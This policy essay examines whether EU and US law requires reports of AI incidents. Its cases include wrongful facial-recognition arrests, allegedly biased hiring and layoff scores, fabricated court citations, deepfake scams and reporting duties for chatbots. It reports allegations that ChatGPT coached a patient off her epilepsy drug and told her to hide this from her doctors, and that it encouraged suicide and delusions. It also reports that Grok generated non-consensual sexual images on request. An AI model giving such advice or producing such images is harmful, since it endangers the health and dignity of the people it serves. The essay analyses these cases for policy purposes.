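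The case could also require a report as serious harm to health. That category includes disabling psychological illness, and the harm does not have to be large-scale. The ACLU describes serious and lasting effects on Williams's mental and physical health. The provider might therefore have to report the arrest because it made Williams ill, but not because it put an innocent woman in jail for six months, which is odd for a law that lists fundamental rights separately.

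Neither arrest proves discrimination. StateScoop describes Williams as white. Yu and Wessler note that most of the people on their list are Black, and that several studies found higher false-match rates for people of colour, women, the young and the old. But the list does not show how many searches police ran on each group, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

### Secret scores and layoffs

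A case can affect many people and still be hard to fit into the Commission's definition. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) allege that the company Eightfold secretly scored job applicants from 0 to 5 for employers. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) reports that they also allege Eightfold collected data on more than a billion workers, and that low scorers were screened out before any human saw their applications. Bloomberg Government reports that Eightfold denies the allegations.

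The two applicants claim that Eightfold skipped disclosures that American law requires for reports on job applicants, not that the scores were biased. In the EU, secret scoring could break data-protection law, which also protects a Charter right, so a serious incident would not have to involve discrimination. But secret scoring may not count as an incident, because the Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and a tool designed to score people secretly is working as planned. The Commission may not intend to apply this description strictly, because the insurance tool in its own example also seems to work as designed.

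The case against Meta does involve discrimination. In May 2026 the company laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its workforce. Twenty-six employees sued in July, alleging that Meta had used AI-assisted scores to choose whom to dismiss. According to Fortune (2026), they say people on medical or family leave could not accumulate many of these scores. They also say Meta did not correct for this. A Meta spokesperson told HR Dive that the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts".

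If the allegations were true and the layoffs had taken place in the EU, they might well count as large-scale. But a company that builds such a system for its own use is both provider and deployer, so Meta itself would have to decide whether the layoffs had broken equality law and, if they had, report them.

The number of plaintiffs is weak evidence about whether the scores discriminated. With a layoff rate of 10%, about 100 of every 1,000 people on leave would lose their jobs even if leave made no difference. If 150 did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Meta knows how many employees were on leave and how many of those it dismissed, but the plaintiffs would have to obtain these figures in court.

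### How many decisions it takes to see a pattern

In the earlier example of a German supermarket chain, the hiring tool rejected nearly everyone with a Turkish or Arabic name, a pattern a manager could spot in an afternoon. A milder bias is much harder to detect, for example if the tool shortlists 30% of applicants with German names and 20% of equally qualified applicants with Turkish or Arabic names.

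The table shows what the chain would see if its results matched those rates exactly. The last column gives the probability that a fair tool, which shortlists 25% of each group, would produce a gap at least as large in either direction.

| Applicants in each group | Shortlisted, German names | Shortlisted, Turkish or Arabic names | Probability with a fair tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 58% |
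| 50 | 15 | 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 12% |
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 2% |
| 400 | 120 | 80 | 0.1% |

Statisticians often treat a gap as more than chance if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. By that standard, the chain could rule out chance with 200 applicants in each group but not with 100, even though its tool had rejected ten extra people for their names in the smaller sample.

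Observed rates also vary by chance, so a biased tool may look fair for a while. To have an 80% chance of detecting this bias, the chain would need about 290 applicants in each group, or 590 in all. If only one applicant in ten has a Turkish or Arabic name, it would need about 1,700 in all. A chain that gets 400 applications a year for manager jobs would take more than four years to collect that many.

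The tool's provider could do it much faster by combining data from its customers. With 20 chains of the same size, it would have 1,700 applications in about 11 weeks. But providers often can't see what happens to applicants after the tool ranks them. The employer has those results but may not know who belongs to which group, because the GDPR restricts collecting data on ethnic origin and names are only a rough guide. Rejected applicants know only the outcome of their own application.

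For facial recognition, the relevant figures are the numbers of searches and false matches for each group. Good Morning America reports that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which Dillon is also suing, oversees the use of the technology across Florida, so it can more easily find a pattern than a town police department with a single wrongful arrest.

Even a clear gap between groups does not prove an infringement. EU law allows an employer to use a criterion that puts one group at a disadvantage if the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. For example, a shop may have a good reason to require fluent German, even if it shortlists fewer recent immigrants as a result. A provider that finds a gap therefore has to judge whether the criterion behind it is legally justified before it knows whether it must report, and it has an incentive to conclude that the criterion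 is justified.

### What Colorado and New York City require

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies that use high-risk AI systems to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination. Developers would have had a similar duty. The act's definition covered unlawful treatment of an individual as well as a group, so the discrimination would not have had to be large-scale to be reportable.

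That duty will never apply, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law drops mandatory impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, also reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its AI Act.

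Colorado's replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the law focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. A person who receives an unfavourable decision can correct wrong data and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and many of the industries likely to use such tools are exempt, as EPIC points out.

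These rights may help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, but they are less useful against the biased supermarket tool. Each applicant's data could be correct, and a human reviewer who sees one file at a time would not notice the pattern.

In New York City, by contrast, an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city has enforced this rule, Local Law 144, since July 2023. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. For sex and for race or ethnicity, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The supermarket tool would score 0.67 (20% divided by 30%), below the 0.8 that American regulators have long used as a rough warning sign.

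The rule sets no minimum score, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. It does not require tests for age or disability bias, and nobody has to send the audit to the city or report discrimination found between audits. The fine for a first violation is at most $500.

Few employers appear to publish audits. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit results from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider can't tell whether an employer has no such tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

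Enforcement has been weak too. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. Relying on complaints works poorly for this kind of harm because victims usually can't see it. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

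### Why not leave it to the courts?

Discrimination was illegal long before employers used AI, and many lawyers and companies doubt that AI discrimination needs a separate reporting duty. AFME argues that employment law and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may already cover events that would count as incidents under the AI Act. An employer is also liable for an unlawful rejection whether a manager or a program made the decision.

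The courts are taking such cases seriously. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants accuse the software company Workday of discrimination through its screening tools. In June 2026 a federal judge let claims under California's civil rights law go ahead, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lawsuits can also change how an organisation behaves. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020, and the settlement he won bars officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. A report to a regulator would not have given him compensation or a right to demand that change.

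But a lawsuit starts with a victim who suspects that an AI system was involved, and it takes far longer than the 15 days that Article 73 would give a provider to report. The ACLU sent its complaints for Kimberlee Williams in April 2026, nearly five years after her arrest, and the AI Incident Database (2026), a public record of AI failures, added her case on 3 May. The *Mobley* case began in 2023, and more than three years later the judge was still deciding which claims could proceed.

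Victims also have to prove their case with data that the company holds. The Meta plaintiffs asked a judge to halt the layoffs until the selection process had been independently audited, according to Engadget's *Former employees sue over Meta's alleged use of biased AI systems*. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that the judge refused a temporary order but left open the possibility of a later one if the parties presented evidence about Meta's criteria and systems. The layoffs could go ahead in the meantime. Meta's employment contracts also require arbitration for such disputes, which is usually private, so the public may never see the data.

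A report would give an authority the provider's information early, and the authority could then question other employers that use the same tool, whereas a court normally deals only with the parties before it. Public enforcement has mattered more in the United States since April 2025, when an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral-looking practices that disadvantage one group. Biased software often produces such cases, and private plaintiffs now have to bring most of them.

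Neither lawsuits nor reporting duties give a company much reason to look for bias. A company that compares its selection rates across groups may create evidence for a future plaintiff, and in the EU it may also trigger a reporting deadline. The AI Act's monitoring rule could counter this only if authorities insisted on such comparisons. New York City's law requires the comparison even if no one has complained, but most of the employers that Wright and colleagues checked had published no evidence of making it.

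## When do harmful advice and false information have to be reported?

A developer rarely has to tell an authority that its general-purpose chatbot gave somebody harmful advice. In the EU, the makers of the most capable models must report a death or serious harm to health, but only if the model led to it, which is hard to prove. Several American states now have laws on companion chatbots, and California's requires operators to report yearly totals rather than individual events. If a chatbot invents a court judgment or a quotation, normally nobody in Europe or the United States has to report it, though courts may punish the person who relied on it.

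### Three lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and say ChatGPT guided him to the decision, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use. The case was still in litigation in September 2026. Brinsa (2026) notes in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* that the allegations are not findings of fact.

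Bowen Wan took the drug lamotrigine to prevent epileptic seizures. Her parents allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, wrote a 25-day plan for stopping the drug and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). She allegedly went from 400 milligrams a day to none, and later died. No court has tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

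The third plaintiff, a California man with bipolar disorder, survived. He alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

The two deaths are not in dispute, and chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote. The parties disagree about what each person would have done without ChatGPT, which the logs cannot show.

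Many similar cases are pending. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed against the company over two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful. Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and failure to discourage suicide. Florida filed a similar suit in June.

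### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That was about 1.2 million people in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI estimated that another 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method can change the figures a lot.

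No law required OpenAI to publish these estimates, and they count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Some ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if it had no effect on anyone. At the world's suicide rate of about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 out of 800 million people would die by suicide each year, and some of them would have talked to ChatGPT in their last weeks. Using a chatbot before dying is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed, and what the chatbot wrote is much better evidence.

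### One death under four sets of rules

Suppose a woman in Lyon died in October 2026 after ChatGPT had helped her stop her epilepsy drug in the way Wan's parents describe.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force, and they would not apply anyway because OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant. Article 55 could apply, but if the woman had used GPT-4o, the model in the Wan case, it would not apply yet. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and providers of models that old have until August 2027 to comply.

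Article 55 would require a report if a newer model had "directly or indirectly" led to her death. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it would have 10 days to tell the AI Office.

California's SB 53 does not require a report when one person dies after bad advice from an AI system, because its list of critical safety incidents does not include such a death. New York and Illinois use the same list.

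If a company sold an app for adjusting doses of epilepsy drugs, American medical-device rules would probably require it to report a death to which the app may have contributed. If ChatGPT gave a patient the same advice as the app about how to stop taking her medicine, OpenAI would normally have no such duty, because it does not sell ChatGPT for treatment. This distinction makes little sense from the patient's point of view.

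### Why causation decides whether a report is due

In the Lyon case, it is uncertain whether stopping the drug killed the woman and whether she would have stopped it without ChatGPT. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an 80% chance that stopping the drug caused her death, and a 60% chance that she would have kept taking it if ChatGPT had told her to see her doctor. If these two judgments are independent, the chance that ChatGPT's advice led to her death is 48%.

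Whether 48% is enough to require a report depends on the rule. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems counts a system as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without the system's fault. If the AI Office applied the same test to models, OpenAI could argue that 48% falls just short. However, the Code of Practice does not require certainty before a company reports, and 48% is far more than a bare suspicion. The American device rules set an even lower bar, since it is enough that a product "may have" contributed.

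Causation is even harder to establish in suicide cases. In its defence in the Raine case, OpenAI cites Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts and the many times ChatGPT told him to get help. Both could be true even if other messages made his death more likely, because someone already at high risk can be put at greater risk. A history of illness therefore doesn't settle the question in the company's favour.

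A company can also argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument concerns liability, whereas a reporting duty depends on whether the company now knows of a likely link between its system and the harm. A lawsuit from the dead person's parents makes it hard for the company to deny knowing that somebody alleges such a link.

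The two questions still affect each other in practice. If a company tells a regulator that its model probably contributed to a death, the family's lawyers could use that statement against it in court. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined reporting systems in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that few manage both to teach people about failures and to hold companies responsible for them, because the threat of penalties discourages candid reports. A chatbot developer also has to judge whether its model caused the harm before it reports, and it has a strong reason to judge in its own favour.

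A law could avoid much of this by using a trigger the developer can check without deciding what caused the harm. For example, it could require a report whenever a developer learns that a user has died and finds signs of crisis or dangerous medical advice in the user's recent chats. The authority would then judge whether the chatbot had contributed. It would receive many reports about deaths the chatbot did not cause, but it could at least compare them.

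### What the companion-chatbot laws ask for

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found that all 12 require operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. They identify four principles that the laws broadly share, and reporting failures to an authority is not one of them. The New York, California and Hawaii laws are in force, and the others take effect in 2027.

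California has two such laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, in September 2026. The table compares what they and New York's law require operators to pass on.

| Law | What the operator must pass on | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, and its protocols on suicidal thoughts | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from 1 July 2027 |
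| California, Adam's Law | News that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the chats | A parent | 1 July 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | Summary of an independent child-safety audit | Attorney general | First audits of existing chatbots due by 1 January 2029 |
| New York | Nothing to the state, though the operator must detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help | Nobody | In force since November 2025 |

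These laws could reach general chatbots as well as apps that people use as virtual friends. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, point out that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not what its maker designed it for, so it probably covers some general-purpose products. It remains unclear which ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

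The annual reports required by SB 243 will contain little information about failures, because they count the crisis referrals an operator made and omit users who needed a referral and didn't get one. Suppose two operators each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year. The first recognises the signs and refers the user to a crisis line in 9,000 cases, and the second does so in only 1,000. The second operator will report the lower number, and a reader could easily conclude that its users were in less distress.

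The state could correct for this if it knew how many users had expressed suicidal thoughts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but it says the report may include only the referral count and the protocols. An operator that wanted to disclose the number of these users would have to publish it elsewhere. The office must post data from the reports online, so the public will at least see the referral counts.

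Adam's Law comes closer to reporting individual cases, but the information goes to the family. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on" conversations with its chatbot must notify a parent, if practicable and not already done, and keep the relevant chats for at least three years. That section does not require the operator to tell the state. The words "based on" also raise the causation problem again, because an operator could say it knew of the death but not of the connection.

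Keeping the chats may be the more useful duty, because parents whose child has died usually know about the death but may not be able to prove what the chatbot wrote. Families can also sue for actual harm if the operator breaks the law's rules on safeguards for children.

California's Adam's Law creates two reporting channels, but neither obliges a company to report its own failures. One lets outsiders report risks to the company, and the other, which the attorney general must open by 2028, lets consumers complain to the state. Descriptions of the law can make it sound stronger than this. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, writes that companies must set up a mechanism to report incidents. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the legislators who wrote the law describe it as "overseen by the Attorney General".

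Under the law's text, a chatbot operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm may either alert the child's parents or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. This duty is narrower than the one described by Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which reports that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law allows the choice because some children would be in more danger if their parents knew.

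Most of Adam's Law protects only users under 18, so it would do little for the man with bipolar disorder or the Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for his pulmonary embolism. Companies that exclude children also avoid most of its duties. According to Forlini, Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law's requirements because it does not allow users under 18, but Eichen and Leong explain that such companies must still check users' ages and publish how they do it.

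Lawmakers may fill some of these gaps soon. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year. If these bills copy California's requirement to report annual totals, the states will receive many reports about safety protocols but will not learn of a particular death unless the family contacts them.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

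The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can order companies to answer detailed questions without first accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from companion chatbots, how they test and monitor the chatbots for harm to children before and after release, and what they do to limit that harm.

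An order like this can produce far more information than SB 243's annual report, because the agency chooses the questions and can ask about internal tests. The advantage of a standing duty is that it applies to every company that meets its conditions and requires a report even when the authority doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. If a teenager dies after using a chatbot from a start-up that never received an order, the start-up has no duty to contact the FTC. A company that did receive one must answer its questions, but doesn't have to report later deaths unless the FTC asks again.

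The public may also wait years for a report on the companies' answers. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

### Invented judgments and false statements

Fabricated citations and other errors in formal records are far more common in the AI Incident Database than deaths linked to chatbots, though they usually do much less harm. Judging by their titles, 11 of the 19 entries that Atherton put in this group concern courts and tribunals. Three more involve newspapers, online news or books, and three involve governments or legislatures, including a State Department map with the wrong name on every African country it labelled. The last two concern a KPMG report with invented citations and the system that misread graduates' names in Arizona.

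The court entries are a small sample. By late 2025, a separate database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, listed more than 500 court decisions about AI-invented material.

A language model produces likely sequences of words, and a plausible case name, year and page number form a likely sequence even if the case doesn't exist. The model can therefore invent a citation without malfunctioning. A lawyer who then submits the citation without looking up the case makes a false statement to the court.

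Reporting duties do not fit such errors, because a false citation mainly costs time and legal fees.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a report when an AI system gives false information to a judge. Systems intended to help courts research and interpret the law are high-risk, while similar tools for lawyers normally are not. If a tribunal in Vienna uses a research tool made for judges in 2029, and the tool produces a fake precedent that decides a case, the provider might have to report an infringement of fundamental rights, because the person's right to a fair trial is arguably at stake. But the Commission's draft would require large-scale interference with those rights, and one ruling would probably not qualify. If the judge had used a general chatbot instead, the high-risk rules would not apply.

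Something similar reportedly happened at India's National Company Law Tribunal in August 2024.

### How courts respond, and whether sanctions replace reports

Courts hold the person who files a document responsible for its contents. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. A judge can punish a breach with a fine large enough to deter others. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 case in New York, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names ChatGPT had attached to invented opinions.

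In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales warned that lawyers who cite false cases may face referral to their regulator, contempt proceedings or, at worst, a police investigation.

Lawyers also have something close to a reporting duty. Under the professional rules in most American states, a lawyer who learns that they have made a false statement of law to a court must correct it. This works better than a duty on the chatbot's developer would, because the lawyer knows what the filing says and the court can act on the correction immediately.

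Sanctions also have the advantage that the opposing side has good reason to check citations, anyone with access to a legal database can do it in minutes, and the judge's decision is usually public. The titles of five of the 11 court entries mention sanctions, including one case in which four lawyers were punished together. Such decisions show the public who made the mistake and often how, whereas California's reports on critical safety incidents are confidential.

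But a sanction punishes the user and doesn't require any change to the product. One of the 11 entries concerns Westlaw CoCounsel, a research tool made for lawyers, which reportedly generated false quotations in *United States v. Farris*. If the same fault affects other customers, fining the lawyer does not require the tool's maker to investigate or warn them. No court totals the errors by product either, so a law firm choosing a tool can't look up how often each one has misled lawyers.

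Fines also depend on what the person has to lose. A lawyer can lose a licence and a reputation. In an Arizona probate appeal, the court reportedly sanctioned a person who had no lawyer. People without lawyers are more likely to trust a chatbot and less able to check its answers.

Outside the courts, often nobody is responsible for checking AI-assisted writing. The Sydney Morning Herald and The Age removed an opinion article after learning that its author had used Microsoft's Copilot without saying so, but that was their own decision. NewsBreak, a news app, reportedly published AI-assisted articles with false information about local community services. A reader who went to the wrong place as a result could have complained only to the publisher.

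Safeguards against false information may be weakest for government papers. When South Africa's white paper included fictitious references, there was no opposing lawyer to look them up and no judge to punish whoever included them. A simple rule could help without involving AI developers, by requiring a ministry that finds invented sources in a published document to issue a public correction that names the AI tool and lists the affected passages.

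## Does anyone have to report deliberate misuse of AI?

In Europe and North America, companies rarely have to tell an authority that somebody has used their AI to deceive, abuse or attack people. American law requires them to report child sexual abuse images, and EU law may require them to report threats to life. Otherwise the law relies mainly on platforms to remove harmful content and on police to catch offenders, and authorities learn little about the AI tools involved.

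### Why misuse fits product-safety rules badly

Many reporting duties come from product-safety law, which assumes that a product has a known maker and that harm usually means the product failed. If a lift drops two floors, an inspector can see that something broke and find the company that built the lift.

Misuse, the largest group in the incident records, rarely works like that. Suppose a man copies a student's voice from an online video, clones it and phones her father to ask for bail money. The cloning tool did what its maker advertised. In its logs, the maker would see only a short recording and a few sentences about money. It would learn of the fraud only if somebody traced the call back to the tool, and usually nobody can. In Atherton's roundup, at least 23 of the 27 scam entries from May to July 2026 name no AI tool in their titles. Two of the titles that do name a tool refer to KT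 and 007TG, platforms that scam networks reportedly used.

Even if an investigator identifies the tool, there may be no company that could have noticed the crime. Many voice and image models are free to download. A person who runs one at home sends no data to its developer, so the offender may be the only one who knows which model produced the fake.

### Could the EU's definition include misuse?

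The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", and the wording allows two readings.

Misuse can count as an incident on the broad reading. Lawmakers listed "incident" separately from "malfunctioning", so it should mean more than a fault. The Commission's draft guidance also includes misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee, and anyone who sells a voice cloner can foresee that it may be used for fraud.

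On the narrow reading, something must go wrong with the system itself. The Act refers to an incident "of an AI system", and the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how the system performs. Under this reading, deliberately misusing a voice cloner is not an incident if the cloner produces a convincing voice as intended.

Under the narrow reading, companies that try to prevent misuse would, awkwardly, have more to report than companies that don't. If a user uses prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards and gets help planning an attack, the safeguards have failed, which looks like an unplanned deviation. A tool with no safeguards can't fail in this way.

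The choice matters less for Article 73 than for Article 55, because voice cloners and image generators are not normally high-risk. Under the broad reading, if a man in Ghent used one of the largest models to plan a fatal stabbing, the model's provider would have ten days to report the death, provided it had signed the Code of Practice. A scam that only took money might not qualify under either reading, since it is unclear whether a purely financial loss counts as serious harm to property.

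### Fraud by impersonation

Deepfake investment adverts allegedly cost 5,000 people in Sweden 500 million kronor, an average of 100,000 kronor (roughly $10,000) each. According to Atherton, a fake politician or celebrity usually recommends an investment in such cases, a social network spreads the video, and the victim ends up on a site that asks for money. The scammers can cheaply adjust the video based on which versions get the most clicks.

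Fraud is a crime whatever tool the offender uses, so prosecutors can charge people who commit it with AI, although many offenders work from abroad under false names. Banks in the EU and Canada must also report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency. These reports describe accounts and payments, and the bank may not know that a deepfake persuaded the customer to pay.

The third possible result is that a platform removes the content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let people report illegal content, including fraudulent adverts, and to act on those reports. When a platform removes content, it must give the person who posted it a reason. Unless the platform is a small company, it must also send a copy of that reason, without personal data, to a public database. The reason does not have to identify the AI tool that made the content.

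The Swedish case could therefore lead to thousands of police complaints, bank reports and removed adverts without anyone learning which generator made the videos. If the maker of a video generator knew that fifty scams had used the same minister's face, it could block requests for that face.

### Sexual images made without consent

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted the results in public replies. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, users generated millions of such images. A month later, users reportedly asked Grok to reveal the redacted faces of children and women in photographs from the Jeffrey Epstein files.

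Unlike most cases of misuse, the Grok case had an identifiable provider, and the evidence was public. Even so, the AI Act did not clearly require a report, because Article 55 would apply only if Grok's underlying model was large enough and the images counted as an infringement of fundamental-rights law.

The Digital Services Act came closer, because it requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess serious risks before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X that covered whether it had done this for Grok. Such an assessment only covers what might happen, so a regulator would still need a separate account of events after the launch.

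In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

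The act leads to removals and prosecutions but not to incident reports. In one federal case under it, a New Jersey man allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. A platform doesn't have to tell the commission about each removal request or tell the developer that its model made the image. If twenty women ask five websites to remove pictures that came from one app, each website's operator sees only the requests sent to that site. Victims also have to find the pictures before they can ask for their removal.

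The EU AI Act's ban on systems that make such images took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban most obviously targets apps that exist to undress people in photographs. For general image generators such as Grok, disputes will probably be about how much the provider did to prevent such images.

The ban could stop some harm at its source, which removal can't do, but it doesn't require providers to report images that get past their safeguards. A separate EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to share manipulated sexual images without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm.

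**Images of children.** American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, including realistic AI images, when they learn of it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house. OpenAI says NCMEC reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026. The company may send several reports about the same user or image, so this figure is not a count of offenders.

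This duty works for misuse because the company only has to recognise an image that is probably illegal. The duty doesn't depend on a malfunction or on proof that the AI caused a particular harm. The police receive evidence about the user, but nobody has to explain how the user got past the model's safeguards. In April 2026, a Pennsylvania man allegedly used Grok to create such material. A prosecutor could win a conviction without finding out whether the same prompt still works for other people.

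### Influence operations

An account linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked it to edit status reports about other covert operations. OpenAI concluded from these reports that Chinese law enforcement was running a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

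The public knows about this because OpenAI chose to publish it. Neither the EU AI Act nor the American state laws on frontier models would normally require a developer to report such a request, and there is even less reason to report one the model refused, because the model caused no harm.

Influence operations are also harder to prosecute than fraud, because much of what they publish is legal. A false video of two politicians holding hands may mislead voters without breaking any law. The AI Act requires organisations that publish deepfakes to label them, but people running a covert campaign have a strong reason to ignore that rule.

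The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, how their services could harm elections and public debate, and to reduce those risks. Independent auditors check the work. The companies send the results to the Commission and publish a version with confidential details removed. A company that ignores these duties can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

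If a foreign agency used a chatbot to write posts for 400 fake accounts before a Belgian election, the platform might remove the accounts and mention the operation in its next risk report. It would not have to send the Commission a separate report within a fixed number of days. The chatbot's developer may know what the operators asked for, while the platform knows how many people saw the posts. Unless they share this information, neither can judge how much the AI helped.

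The law also leaves out many of the recorded operations, including the cluster of entries about Kosovo, which is outside the EU.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

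Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account, in which she had described scenarios of gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company to tell Canadian police, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology policy. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but didn't contact the police until after the attack.

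O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. The reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the account to the police if it found the same one today. After the attack, the company discovered that the attacker had used ChatGPT through a second account despite the ban, and it gave that account to the police.

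It is uncertain whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Diab writes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that police already knew the attacker well. Officers had made several mental-health visits to her home and had seized firearms there, which the lawful owner later got back. Still, the chats might have given police a reason to look again.

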